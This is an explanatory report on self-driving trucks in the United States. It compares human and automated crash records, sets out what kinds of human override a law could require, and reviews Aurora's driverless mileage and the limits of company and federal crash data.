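# Self-driving trucks and road safety: the evidence, and whether requiring a human override helps or harms

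## Levels of automation and the kinds of human control a law can require

A self-driving truck is a heavy goods vehicle with sensors, computers and software that can steer, accelerate and brake it in traffic. Several American companies now haul freight with these trucks, mostly on freeways in Texas and nearby states. A trained driver watches from behind the wheel on some trips, the person aboard has no driving duty on others, and some trucks have run with nobody in the cab.

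People disagree about whether the law should require a human who can take control. A bill drafted in the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) would let highly automated trucks cross state lines without a driver, either aboard or remote, while truck drivers' unions want a person in the cab. Supporters of a human override expect people to catch the machine's mistakes. Opponents reply that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely makes mistakes, and that taking the wheel in a hurry can itself cause a crash. Evidence can settle part of this dispute, but "self-driving" and "human override" each cover several different arrangements, and a study of one provides little information about the others.

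### Levels 2, 3 and 4

The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The taxonomy sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (a system that can drive wherever a competent person could). The argument over trucks concerns Levels 2, 3 and 4, which differ in who watches the road and who responds when the system cannot continue driving.

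At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but it recognises only some of what happens on the road, so a human driver must supervise it throughout. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on the SAE standard, gives this test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." For example, a tractor-trailer on an interstate with lane centring and adaptive cruise control switched on holds its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. If a brake sticks and the truck starts pulling to the left, the driver has to notice and correct it.

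A Level 3 system does the whole driving task, including watching the road. The human may stop supervising but must stay ready to take over on request. For example, a Level 3 truck might drive itself through a freeway traffic jam while the driver looks at something else. If it reaches a crash scene that it cannot get past, it sounds an alert, and the driver takes the wheel and steers around the wreck. SAE International expects the system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after such an alert. A Level 3 truck may be able to pull over by itself where the shoulder is clear, but it needs the human because it cannot do so in every case.

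A Level 4 system must also handle its own failures, such as a computer failing on the road, within the conditions its maker designed it for. The U.S. Department of Transportation, in describing a study of Level 4 trucks, specifies that the human driver "will not be asked to take over control". Aurora, a developer of automated trucks, describes its system as Level 4. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the company is rolling out the system's newest version with the truck maker International.

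The SAE definition of Level 4 allows a person to sit in the truck's driver's seat, and even to drive for part of the trip, as long as safety never depends on that person responding. People often equate Level 4 with an empty cab, and *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?* (Fong, 2026) defines it more narrowly than SAE does, as driving with no human driver present.

Engineers use the term "automated driving system" (ADS) for the hardware and software that do the entire driving task at Level 3 or above. A Level 2 product is not an ADS, even if it steers well.

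Below Level 5, every ADS works only within stated operating conditions, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. SAE International gives the example of a truck that takes parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by prescribed roads and only in daylight. Narrow conditions make a system easier to build. They also make its crash record look better, because the record excludes driving in conditions the system avoids, such as fog. The trade magazine Overdrive's *Aurora adds 1K-mile 'driverless' lane* (2026) reports that, according to Aurora, bad weather kept its fleet off the road roughly 40% of the time in 2025, though newer software lets the trucks drive in more of it.

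When an ADS cannot continue, the truck needs a safe stop, meaning a stable, stationary state that lowers the risk of a crash. The familiar example is parking on the shoulder with the hazard lights on, but the SAE definition also allows stopping in the lane of travel, which is much worse on a busy freeway. A truck may need to make a safe stop even when nothing has failed. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) gives the example of police diverting heavy trucks off a freeway onto roads outside their operating conditions. Even a well-parked truck poses a small problem if nobody is aboard, because drivers normally set out warning triangles behind a stopped trailer. Fong notes that US regulators recently allowed warning beacons on the cab instead.

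An SAE level describes what the manufacturer intends the finished product to do, and no test can establish it. A Level 4 prototype therefore counts as Level 4 even while a test driver sits at the wheel, ready to brake. So a crash rate for "Level 4 trucks" may be based largely on miles driven under human supervision.

### Four meanings of "human override"

An override is any human action that cancels or replaces the system's control of the truck. A takeover occurs when the human assumes control, either at the system's request or unprompted. A law that requires "a human able to override the system" could mean any of four arrangements.

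A law could require a safety operator, a trained driver at the wheel who watches the road and the system for the whole trip. The operator gets no warning and has to see the hazard, realise that the system is mishandling it, and act in the time left, which may be a second or two. Developers rely on safety operators during testing, and California's 2026 rules make testing with one a precondition for driverless testing (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The operator is in effect doing a Level 2 driver's job, except that the system may go thousands of miles without needing help.

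A milder rule would require a driver who must take over on request, which is the Level 3 role. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking in the United States, holds that up to Level 3 a licensed driver must sit behind the wheel, ready to take over, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Seeks Input on Regulating Autonomous Commercial Vehicle Safety*. The driver need not monitor anything. SAE International compares this to hearing a telephone ring without having been listening for it. The driver has several seconds to respond, perhaps more if the maker allows it. But under the SAE standard, the driver must also react to an obvious mechanical failure, such as a tyre blowout, without any alert, and that can leave much less time.

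A driver may also fail to respond at all. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a new United Nations technical regulation requires a system that depends on a human to check that the person is ready before handing over control, and to stop the truck safely if the person does not respond.

The law could instead require a control that anyone aboard may use, such as an emergency stop lever or button. The person using it would not need a licence, and would not have to stay alert or respond within a set time. The law would still have to settle how quickly the truck must respond. SAE International expects a Level 3 system to give up control as soon as the driver asks for it, but allows a Level 4 system to delay. A truck in a tight curve might release the steering only gradually, as the person's own steering shows that he or she is back in control. A truck in a closely spaced convoy might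 leave the convoy first, because human drivers may be unable to keep such short gaps safely. A law that required an instant response would rule out these delays and could make the control more dangerous to use.

Steering wheels and pedals are controls of this sort. US regulators have proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles that only an ADS can drive, while vehicles that people can also drive would keep their manual controls (Commercial Carrier Journal, *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*). The pedal rule is part of a federal standard for light vehicles, so the proposal matters for heavy trucks mainly as a sign of which vehicles regulators think need manual controls.

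Finally, the law could accept a remote supervisor who can steer or brake the truck over a data link. The supervisor may watch continuously or wait for a request. They have less time to act than someone in the cab, because the link takes time to carry video one way and commands the other, and they cannot feel the truck pull or shudder. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that FMCSA's position is that the rules on licences, drug testing and working hours should apply to remote drivers as they do to drivers at the wheel. Under the SAE definitions, a system that ever relies on a remote human to rescue it is Level 3, even if its maker labels it differently.

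### Observers and remote assistants

Two other people turn up around automated trucks, and neither provides an override in any of these senses.

An observer rides in the cab but is not expected to drive. Aurora launched its first driverless service between Dallas and Houston in April 2025, and it put someone in the back of the cab on trips with bad weather in the forecast. If the weather turned, the truck would pull itself over and stop, and that person could then switch to manual mode and finish the trip, according to Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025). In May the truck maker PACCAR asked for a person in the driver's seat because its vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora moved the observer forward, and its chief executive, Urmson (2025), wrote in *Updating Our Driverless Operations* that this person "will not operate the vehicle".

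John Sova, a roadside inspection specialist at the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, told Overdrive that legal limits on driving hours apply to a safety driver who is in a Level 4 truck to intervene, but not to an observer.

Job titles are a poor guide to whether someone in the truck might take control. Kodiak, another developer, has a "safety observer" in its trucks between Dallas and Houston. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reported as news that the trucks were completing the run without the observer taking control, which suggests that the observer could have. Anyone who might take control while the truck is moving is in effect a safety operator. A licensed driver within reach of a working brake pedal will probably use it if a crash looks imminent, whatever company policy says, so miles with an observer in the front seat are weaker evidence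 about driverless trucks than miles with nobody there.

Remote assistance means advice or route approval from a person outside the truck who does not steer or brake it. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the automated driving system (ADS) to proceed. The ADS does all the driving before and after. Because the vehicle has already stopped, the assistant can take a minute to decide, though misidentifying the object could still cause a crash.

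### Why seconds cost more in a truck

A late human response is more dangerous in a truck than in a car. At the same speed, a loaded truck of 36 tonnes carries 18 times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car, and whatever it hits absorbs much of that energy. A car driver who cannot stop in time may swerve, but the same swerve can roll a loaded trailer or fold it against the cab. Truck drivers therefore have to rely on braking, and trucks brake less sharply than cars.

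The distance a vehicle needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes take effect, and a the deceleration once they do. When a human has to act, most of t is takeover time: the time from a request or a hazard to the person's first effective steering or braking. Take a truck at 65 mph, or 29 metres per second, and an illustrative deceleration of 4.5 m/s². Braking alone then takes about 94 m. A car that managed 7.5 m/s² would need about 56 m. Each second of delay adds another 29 m.

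The last column below gives the truck's speed as it passes the point where an immediate response would have brought it to rest.

| Delay | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Speed at the 94 m point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 94 m | 0 mph |
| 1 s | 29 m | 123 m | 36 mph |
| 2 s | 58 m | 152 m | 51 mph |
| 3 s | 87 m | 181 m | 63 mph |
| 5 s | 145 m | 239 m | 65 mph |

So one second of hesitation can turn a near miss into a collision at 36 mph. A wet road, a downhill grade or worn brakes would lengthen every distance in the table.

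The delay affects the four kinds of override differently. With a safety operator, the truck keeps getting closer to the hazard until the operator acts. When the system asks a driver to take over, it keeps driving during the delay, so the truck is not out of control. But the truck travels 290 m in ten seconds at this speed, so to give ten seconds' notice the system has to detect its own limit at least that far ahead. If a remote supervisor's data link added half a second, the truck would travel about 15 m farther before responding than it would with a person in the cab. With a stop button, the truck doesn't start to stop until someone thinks to press the button.

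### The two comparisons

Much of the public argument treats two questions as one, though they need different evidence. The first is whether an automated truck crashes less often than a human-driven truck on the same roads in the same weather, which bears on whether automated trucks should be on the road at all. The second is whether an automated truck crashes less often with a human in one of these four roles than the same truck, with the same system and route, does without one. The case for an override law depends on the second answer, which could differ by role. Even if a system outperforms human drivers, adding a safety operator could reduce crashes further, or increase them if the operator's takeovers cause more crashes than they prevent.

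## How often human-driven trucks crash, and why

To judge whether automated trucks crash less often than human-driven ones, we need a crash rate for human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, counts every fatal crash and estimates the number of nonfatal ones from a sample of police reports. It defines a large truck as one with a weight rating above 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so its figures cover delivery trucks and some heavy pickups as well as tractor-trailers.

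In 2024, 5,340 people died in crashes involving large trucks, according to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). Of these, 920 (17%) were in a truck, 3,753 were in or on other vehicles, and most of the remaining 667 were pedestrians and cyclists. In collisions between one truck and one passenger vehicle, 96% of the occupants who died were in the passenger vehicle, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. An empty cab would spare truck occupants even if the truck crashed just as often, but about five in six of the people killed are outside the cab.

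FMCSA's *Large Truck and Bus Crash Facts 2022* (2025) gives these rates per mile:

| Crashes involving a large truck, 2022 | Number | Per 100 million truck miles |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 5,279 | 1.59 |
| Injury | 114,000 | 34.5 |
| Property damage only | 384,000 | 115.9 |
| All police-reported | about 503,000 | about 152 |

Human-driven trucks have about one police-reported crash every 660,000 miles and one fatal crash every 63 million. A self-driving fleet that has driven a few million miles would probably have had no fatal crashes even if it drove no better than people do.

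Trucks get into fewer crashes per mile than cars, but their crashes are deadlier. For every 100 million miles that each type of vehicle drove in 2022, FMCSA counted 36 trucks and 89 passenger vehicles in injury crashes. Over the same distance, it counted 1.76 trucks and 1.62 passenger vehicles in fatal crashes.

Changes in method make the long-term trend hard to judge. In 2007 the government began estimating truck mileage differently, and the total jumped to 304 billion miles from 223 billion the year before. The fatal crash rate dropped from 1.95 to 1.38, though the number of fatal crashes fell by only 3%. The rate has risen since its low of 1.03 in 2009, a recession year.

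The National Safety Council's *Large Trucks* puts the number of trucks in fatal crashes per mile 9% higher in 2024 than ten years before, but NHTSA's 2016 reclassification of 329 pickups in fatal crashes as large trucks is large enough to account for nearly all of the increase. The rate rose to 1.76 per 100 million miles in 2022, then fell by 2024 to about 1.58, the same as in 2016. Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* reports that NHTSA projects fewer road deaths in every US region for 2025, but the truck figures stop at 2024.

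### Which human drivers make a fair comparison

The national average is a poor benchmark for automated trucks that run mainly on freeways. IIHS found that 30% of deaths in truck crashes in 2024 occurred on interstates and freeways, 51% on other major roads and 18% on minor roads. Of the car occupants killed in two-vehicle crashes with trucks, 32% died in head-on collisions and another 26% died when the front of a truck hit the side of their car. Both kinds of crash are uncommon on divided roads without junctions.

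IIHS does not split truck mileage by road type, so its figures give no freeway death rate directly. They do allow a rough calculation. Large trucks drove 329.6 billion miles in 2024, according to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*, which makes the overall rate 1.62 deaths per 100 million miles. The freeway rate then depends on what share of those miles trucks drove on freeways:

| Assumed share of truck miles on freeways | Deaths per 100 million miles, freeways | Deaths per 100 million miles, other roads |
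|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.20 | 1.90 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 2.28 |
| 60% | 0.80 | 2.85 |

If trucks drive 50% of their miles on freeways, a freeway-only automated fleet that matched the national average death rate would have about 70% more deaths per mile than human truckers have on freeways. Freeways would be as dangerous as the average road only if trucks drove 30% of their miles there, which seems unlikely because so much of the mileage is long-haul freight.

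Truck type shifts the benchmark in the opposite direction. Combination trucks, mostly tractors with trailers, drove 59% of large-truck miles in 2022, according to FMCSA's *2024 Pocket Guide to Large Truck and Bus Statistics* (2025). IIHS found that crashes involving tractor-trailers accounted for 58% of large-truck crash deaths in 2024. Tractor-trailers presumably drive more of their miles on freeways than delivery trucks do. If so, their similar death rate per mile suggests that they are deadlier than smaller trucks on the same type of road.

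A fair comparison between human-driven and automated trucks also has to match weather and crash definitions. Human truckers drive through much of the fog and ice that kept Aurora's fleet parked, so their record should be limited to the conditions in which the automated trucks ran. A scrape that nobody reports to the police is missing from the human total, but an automated truck's sensors may record it. FreightWaves' *Large truck crash fatalities fell 11% in 2023* explains that even federal databases differ: FMCSA's own crash file covers commercial trucks, while NHTSA also counts noncommercial vehicles such as heavy pickups.

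A carrier might also ask whether an automated truck is safer than its own best drivers. In *Who will celebrate the 1-million-mile safe autonomous truck driver?*, Mihelic describes 429 drivers at the 2026 National Truck Driving Championships who had more than 774 million crash-free miles between them. They averaged 1.8 million miles each, or about 30 years at the typical 59,000 miles a year. In 2025 the carrier J.B. Hunt honoured 54 drivers who had each driven at least two million miles without a crash, including five who had passed five million.

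These records don't provide a crash rate, because the organisers picked the drivers for having no crashes. Luck also plays some part. At the average rate of about 1.5 crashes per million miles, drivers would average 2.7 crashes in 1.8 million miles, but about one in 15 would have none by chance. Over five million miles, only about one in 1,800 would have none, so luck is a much weaker explanation, though easy routes might help explain such a record. A proper benchmark would pick drivers or fleets by their record in one period and count their crashes in the next.

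The choice of human baseline matters for policy. The national average includes tired drivers, drunk drivers and badly maintained trucks. An automated truck could beat that average and still be less safe than a careful carrier's human-driven trucks, especially if those trucks already have automatic emergency braking.

### How the causation study assigned reasons

The main national evidence on why trucks crash comes from the Large Truck Crash Causation Study, which FMCSA and NHTSA ran from 2001 to 2003. FMCSA's *Report to Congress on the Large Truck Crash Causation Study* (2006) covers 967 crashes at 24 sites in 17 states. Every crash involved at least one large truck and injured or killed someone, and 251 people died in total.

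A researcher and a state truck inspector went to each scene as soon as they could. The researcher interviewed drivers and witnesses, using a 28-page form for truck drivers that covered sleep, work schedule, distraction and pay. The inspector checked the truck's brakes, tyres and cargo, and the driver's logbook. Researchers later telephoned the trucking companies and read police and hospital records. If a driver had died or was too badly hurt to talk, they interviewed someone else instead.

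Crash experts then coded each case, starting with the "critical event", the action or event that made the collision unavoidable, given reasonable driving skill and vehicle handling. Next they chose a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for that event, and assigned it to one vehicle. Finally, they listed the "associated factors", conditions that were present whether or not they contributed to the crash.

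In an example from FMCSA, an SUV turns left at a junction into the path of a tow truck. The critical event is the turn, and the critical reason is that the SUV driver failed to look properly. The SUV driver had also been drinking and was tired, while the truck driver was hurrying and talking to a passenger. Coders recorded all four as associated factors but assigned the critical reason only to the SUV.

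After weighting, the sample represented 141,000 trucks in serious crashes nationwide. Coders assigned the critical reason for the crash to 55% of these trucks. In crashes between a truck and a passenger vehicle, they assigned it to the truck 44% of the time.

The 55% figure is higher partly because it includes trucks that crashed alone, where coders seldom had anyone else to assign the critical reason to. In *Three Large Truck Crash Categories*, Knipling separates single-vehicle crashes from the others because the truck driver's contribution is so different. About 38,000 of the 141,000 trucks crashed alone. If coders assigned the critical reason to nearly all of those, they assigned it to only about 38% of the trucks in multi-vehicle crashes.

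Among only the trucks assigned the critical reason, that reason was the driver in 87% of cases, the vehicle in about 10%, and the weather or road in 2% or 3%. FMCSA's *The Large Truck Crash Causation Study* (2007), which uses a slightly revised sample of 963 crashes, breaks down the driver's share. Bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions, made up 38% of all reasons assigned to trucks. Failures to notice something made up 28%, and falling asleep or becoming incapacitated made up 12%. Poor handling, such as overcorrecting, made up most of the rest of the driver's share.

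The truck driver's error was the critical reason for 48% of the trucks in serious crashes (55% × 87%), the figure that matters most for automation. For crashes between trucks and passenger vehicles, it was about 38%.

People have also blamed car drivers too much. Before the FMCSA study, safety experts commonly blamed them for up to 75% of car–truck crashes, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA study cites drivers as top reason for crashes*. The experts relied on police reports of fatal crashes, which often leave only the truck driver alive to describe what happened.

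*Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer but weaker sample of 53 major North American truck crashes from 2021 to 2026. It attributes 58.5% of them to truck drivers and 24.5% to other vehicles. The sample favours dramatic crashes because it was drawn from official investigations and news reports, so these percentages are not national estimates.

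### Why automation would not prevent nine crashes in ten

Advocates of automation often say that human error causes about nine in ten crashes. For trucks, that figure has a credible source. When FMCSA announced a study of truck crashes, it said that the critical reason for 88% of them was something a driver did or failed to do. But that total includes errors by drivers of other vehicles, and automating a truck would not stop a tired motorist from drifting across the centre line into it.

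The critical reason is also only the last of the factors that lead to a crash. FMCSA points out that, short of a catastrophic failure, the driver is effectively the last party who can prevent a crash, and it warns against treating any single coded variable as the cause. If a truck with worn brakes runs into a queue of traffic, coders might attribute the crash to the driver for following too closely, but a computer following at the same distance with the same brakes could hit the same queue.

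An automated system cannot fall asleep, but it can fail to recognise a pedestrian or misjudge another vehicle's speed. Most of the truck drivers' critical errors were in recognition or decision-making, which software also has to do. Crash files also leave out the crashes that drivers avoided, as Mihelic notes. A replacement for human drivers has to avoid those crashes as well as the drivers' mistakes.

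A simple formula shows how much these points matter. Let *p* be the share of truck-driver-error crashes that automation would prevent, *q* the share of all other serious truck crashes that it would prevent, and *n* the new crashes it would cause, as a fraction of today's total. The net reduction is

0.48*p* + 0.52*q* − *n*

With illustrative values of 80% for *p*, 10% for *q* and 10% for *n*, crashes fall by about a third, a large gain but far short of 90%. To reach 90%, a system that prevented every crash that began with the truck driver, and caused no new ones, would still have to prevent about 81% of the crashes that began with another driver, a mechanical fault or the road.

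The best reply from supporters of automation concerns the value of *q*. The study's coders asked whether a driver of reasonable skill could have avoided the collision, and a system with all-round sensors and faster braking might do better than such a driver. It might also save lives in crashes it cannot avoid, by slowing the truck before impact. The study does not show how large the benefit would be, because none of its drivers had such a system.

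### Which causes automation could remove

FMCSA compared the trucks that got the critical reason with those that did not, to see which factors were more common in the first group. It calls the result "relative risk", but the numbers only make sense as odds ratios. More than half of all the trucks got the critical reason, so no factor could make that 56 times as likely.

| Factor | Share of trucks in serious crashes | Odds ratio | What automation could change |
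|---|---|---|---|
| Brake problems | 29% | 2.7 | Little without better maintenance |
| Too fast for conditions | 23% | 7.7 | Much, if the system judges conditions well |
| Driver fatigue | 13% | 8.0 | Removes it while no human drives |
| Inattention | 9% | 17.1 | Removes it, but sensors can miss things |
| Distraction outside the truck | 8% | 5.1 | Same as for inattention |
| Tyre problems | 6% | 2.5 | Little without better maintenance |
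| Following too closely | 5% | 22.6 | Most of it |
| Cargo shift | 4% | 56.3 | Little, though smoother driving may help |
| Distraction inside the truck | 2% | 5.8 | Removes it |

The percentages overlap, because a tired driver may also be speeding. Some of the odds ratios are also inflated, because coders could list a behavior such as following too closely as both an associated factor and the critical reason. This affects the ratios for fatigue and brake problems less.

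Driver fatigue is the clearest reason to automate trucks. The odds ratio implies that roughly 21% of the trucks assigned the critical reason for a crash had a tired driver, compared with about 3% of the other trucks. Removing fatigue could therefore prevent at most about a fifth of the serious crashes that trucks set off, and the true gain would be smaller because some of those tired drivers would have crashed anyway. In crashes between trucks and passenger vehicles, coders recorded fatigue twice as often for the car driver as for the truck driver, and automating the truck would not make the car driver less tired. A law requiring a safety operator would also put a person who can get tired back in the cab.

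Software can obey a speed limit and keep a fixed following distance. The fixed gap helps in steady traffic, though cars will still cut into it. Driving "too fast for conditions" is harder to prevent, because a truck may be under the speed limit and still going too fast for ice or a hidden queue, so the system has to recognise the danger before it can slow down.

Self-driving trucks would still have most of the vehicle defects that cause crashes. Lu and colleagues describe a 2024 crash in British Columbia in which a wheel came off a dump truck and struck an oncoming SUV. A proper inspection before the trip would have prevented it. Without a driver, someone at the depot would have to inspect the truck before departure. Sensors may catch some faults, such as low tyre pressure, but a self-driving truck with bad brakes still cannot brake hard.

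Drunk driving is also less common among truck drivers than among car drivers, so automating trucks would remove less of it. In fatal crashes in 2024, 4% of large-truck drivers had a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or higher, compared with 25% of car drivers, according to NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2024 Data* (2026).

### The follow-up study

All of these causation figures are more than 20 years old. In 2020, Congress gave FMCSA $30 million for a new study, and it broadened the study's scope the next year. The first phase is to investigate 2,000 fatal crashes in about 30 states, according to FMCSA's *Heavy-Duty Truck Study* (2025). It covers only trucks above 26,000 pounds, which make up about 70% of the large trucks in fatal crashes. That makes it more suitable than the old sample for comparison with automated tractor-trailers, but the first phase will provide no evidence on injury crashes,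 which are far more common. FMCSA plans to study serious injury crashes in a later phase.

Transport Topics' *FMCSA Announces Plans to Launch Fatal Large Truck Crash Study* reported that the agency aimed to start two years of data collection in early 2026. In March 2026, FMCSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Information Collection Renewal* still described the collection as upcoming and included plans for a second phase on medium-sized trucks. Even if investigators started on time, they would not finish collecting data until 2028. Until then, the best national evidence on why trucks crash dates from before smartphones and automatic emergency braking became common.

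## The road record of self-driving trucks

One company, Aurora, accounts for almost all the freeway miles that heavy trucks have driven in the United States without a person responsible for driving. It publishes its mileage mainly in letters to shareholders, as round totals with no breakdown by weather or road type.

| Date | Aurora's total "driverless" miles |
|---|---|
| Early October 2025 | 100,000 |
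| January 2026 | 250,000 |
| April 2026 | 370,000 |
| June 2026 | about 440,000 |

The first three totals come from Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) and *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026). The June figure comes from Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). The totals are approximate. For example, Aurora described the January total as nearly triple the early October total, though 250,000 is only 2.5 times 100,000.

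In October and April, Aurora reported zero collisions "attributed" to the Aurora Driver, the company's ADS. The April claim covers 370,000 miles. The calculations below assume that Aurora had no such collisions through 440,000 miles.

This is a small amount of driving. Aurora reports that each truck it runs for the carrier Werner averages more than 4,000 miles a week, or about 225,000 a year. At that pace, one truck would cover 440,000 miles in about two years. Drivers at the 2026 national championships averaged four times that distance without a crash.

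Growth also slowed in early 2026. Aurora added 150,000 miles between October and January, 120,000 between January and April, and about 70,000 between April and June, though the last interval may be a little shorter. Aurora had only five trucks operating in October 2025 and expected to have ten driverless trucks running by the end of that year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*. By April 2026 it was running what it called a "leaner active fleet" while it prepared a new one.

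### Who was in the cab

Aurora counts a mile as driverless if the automated driving system did all the driving and nobody aboard was expected to help. That includes miles with an observer in the driver's seat, and nearly all of the 440,000 miles seem to have had one.

PACCAR asked for observers a couple of weeks after the service began, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. In May 2026, Aurora said it was still about to launch a fleet of trucks that could run without a "partner-requested observer". FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that it launched them in July. So up to the end of June, the trucks had run with nobody in the driver's seat for only about two weeks.

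The trucks can't have driven many miles in those two weeks. Even if all five of the trucks from October 2025 had each driven 4,000 miles a week from the first day, they would have covered only 40,000 miles. The real number is probably much lower.

| Person in the driver's seat | Aurora's miles |
|---|---|
| Safety operator, supervising | about 4.9 million by April 2026 |
| Observer, not expected to drive | at least 400,000 by June 2026 |
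| Nobody | at most about 40,000 by June 2026 |

The first row is Aurora's 5.3 million commercial miles minus its driverless miles, and it leaves out test driving without customers' freight. The other two rows are estimates based on the dates and fleet size.

Miles driven with an observer aboard are nearly as informative as miles with an empty seat if no observer ever touched the controls. But if observers braked a few times, they might have prevented collisions that Aurora would have had to attribute to its own system. A published count of such interventions would largely settle how much the observers matter, but the first-quarter letter doesn't include one.

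The supervised miles can't fill this gap in the evidence. Aurora's claim of zero attributed collisions applies only to the driverless miles, and even a perfect record over 5.3 million miles would mostly show how the automated driving system performs with a trained operator.

### Other operators

Kodiak, Aurora's closest American rival on long-haul routes, had no driverless long-haul service as of September 2026. The company planned to launch one by the end of the year and said it had completed 93% of its safety case, the structured argument that the truck is safe enough to run, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Kodiak already runs trucks with nobody aboard in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico, where they haul sand largely on private, unpaved roads. Those trucks travel slowly and meet little traffic, so their record is little evidence of how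 a truck behaves at 65 mph among cars.

The truck maker Volvo is also behind Aurora. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo and its partners had launched a service in Texas. But Volvo does not plan to start driverless operations with its factory-built trucks until the first quarter of 2027, according to Transport Topics. PACCAR's chief executive, Preston Feight, told investors in July 2026 that the company did not yet plan to take drivers out of its automated trucks.

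Popa (2026), *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that Aurora and Kodiak received the state's first permits to test automated heavy trucks in August 2026. Testing in California will add to the miles self-driving trucks have driven, but the state's rules allow only supervised driving at first.

A few other American trucks have run with nobody aboard. In December 2021 TuSimple, a developer that later closed its US business, sent a tractor-trailer about 80 miles from Tucson towards Phoenix. Also in 2021, Gatik began running driverless box trucks for Walmart in Arkansas, on a short fixed route between two sites. Box trucks on a few miles of familiar streets have different kinds of crashes from tractor-trailers on freeways, so adding Gatik's miles to Aurora's would not produce a meaningful crash rate.

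Chinese fleets have driven much farther, but mostly with drivers. Inceptio, for example, supplies systems for long-haul trucks that a driver supervises from the wheel. Pony.ai has developed convoys in which a person rides in the lead truck and the trucks behind follow it automatically. Following is easier than driving alone because a truck can copy much of its path and speed from the lead truck. China also has many driverless trucks in mines and ports, where there is no public traffic.

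### What "no attributed collisions" leaves out

An attributed collision is one that the operating company judges its own system to have caused. A large share of truck crashes begin with another road user. In the federal causation study, coders assigned the critical reason to the other vehicle in 56% of crashes between a truck and a passenger vehicle. If those trucks had been an automated fleet and its operator had applied the same standard, it would have left more than half of those crashes out of its count of attributed collisions.

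We can learn almost nothing about the truck from some of the missing crashes. If a drunk driver hits a tractor-trailer waiting at a red light, no driving system could have done much to prevent it. Other cases are less clear. Suppose an automated truck brakes hard on the freeway because its software mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and a car runs into the back of the trailer. The car was following too closely, so the company might reasonably attribute the collision to the car's driver. But the crash would not have happened if the truck had kept going, and hitting a trailer at speed can kill the people in the car.

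A truck can also cause a crash without touching anything, such as when two cars collide while swerving around a truck that has stopped in its lane. Many carriers use a broader standard that would catch more of these cases. They ask whether a crash was "preventable", meaning that their driver could reasonably have avoided it, whoever was legally at fault. An ADS with all-round sensors and constant attention should do well on that standard, so its developers have a good reason to publish how many of its crashes were preventable.

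The record also lacks near misses, traffic violations and unnecessary stops. These happen much more often than crashes, so even a small fleet could provide useful data on them within months. A truck that repeatedly stopped in a lane of moving traffic would be a hazard even if every driver behind it had so far steered around it.

Aurora's claim has some strengths. It covers "collisions" without stating a minimum severity, so it presumably includes scrapes that nobody would report to the police. Aurora also submitted the April figure to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and a company that lies to its investors about past events risks being sued, so Aurora is unlikely to have invented the mileage total. The risk of a lawsuit is a weaker check on how Aurora attributes collisions, because the company could honestly make a judgement that an outside investigator would dispute.

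### The federal crash files

The main public check on company claims is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. A company must report a qualifying crash if the automated driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so it can't leave out a crash because someone grabbed the wheel at the last moment.

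The order applies regardless of fault, so it covers crashes in which another vehicle hits the truck. It also covers crashes involving only other road users if the automated vehicle's braking or steering contributed, or allegedly contributed, to them. If a car hit a barrier while avoiding a stopped truck, the crash could therefore appear in the federal files even if the truck was undamaged and its operator did not attribute the crash to the ADS.

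In May 2022, a tractor-trailer forced a supervised Waymo test truck off a Texas interstate and drove away. The Waymo employee on board was hurt. A count of collisions attributed to automated trucks would leave this crash out, but a regulator would still want to know whether the Waymo truck could have braked earlier or moved over before the other truck reached it.

NHTSA publishes the reports as a table with one row per report. The columns include the operating company, the type of road, what each vehicle was doing before the crash, where the damage was, and whether a driver or operator was in the vehicle. Someone counting driverless truck crashes has to remove the robotaxis, which account for most of the ADS reports, and then the trucks that had safety operators. The last step can wrongly exclude Aurora's driverless trucks, because a company could describe an observer in the driver's seat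 as an operator.

The files have several other limits:

- NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the files alone. The miles have to come from the company.
- The companies write the descriptions of the crashes themselves, and they can ask NHTSA to withhold the text as confidential business information. Without the text, it can be impossible to tell why a truck braked.
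- Two companies, such as a developer and a truck maker, may both report the same crash. Counting rows would then count it twice.
- A company can only report a crash that it knows about. A 53-foot trailer can clip a mirror or a signpost without the tractor's sensors registering it.
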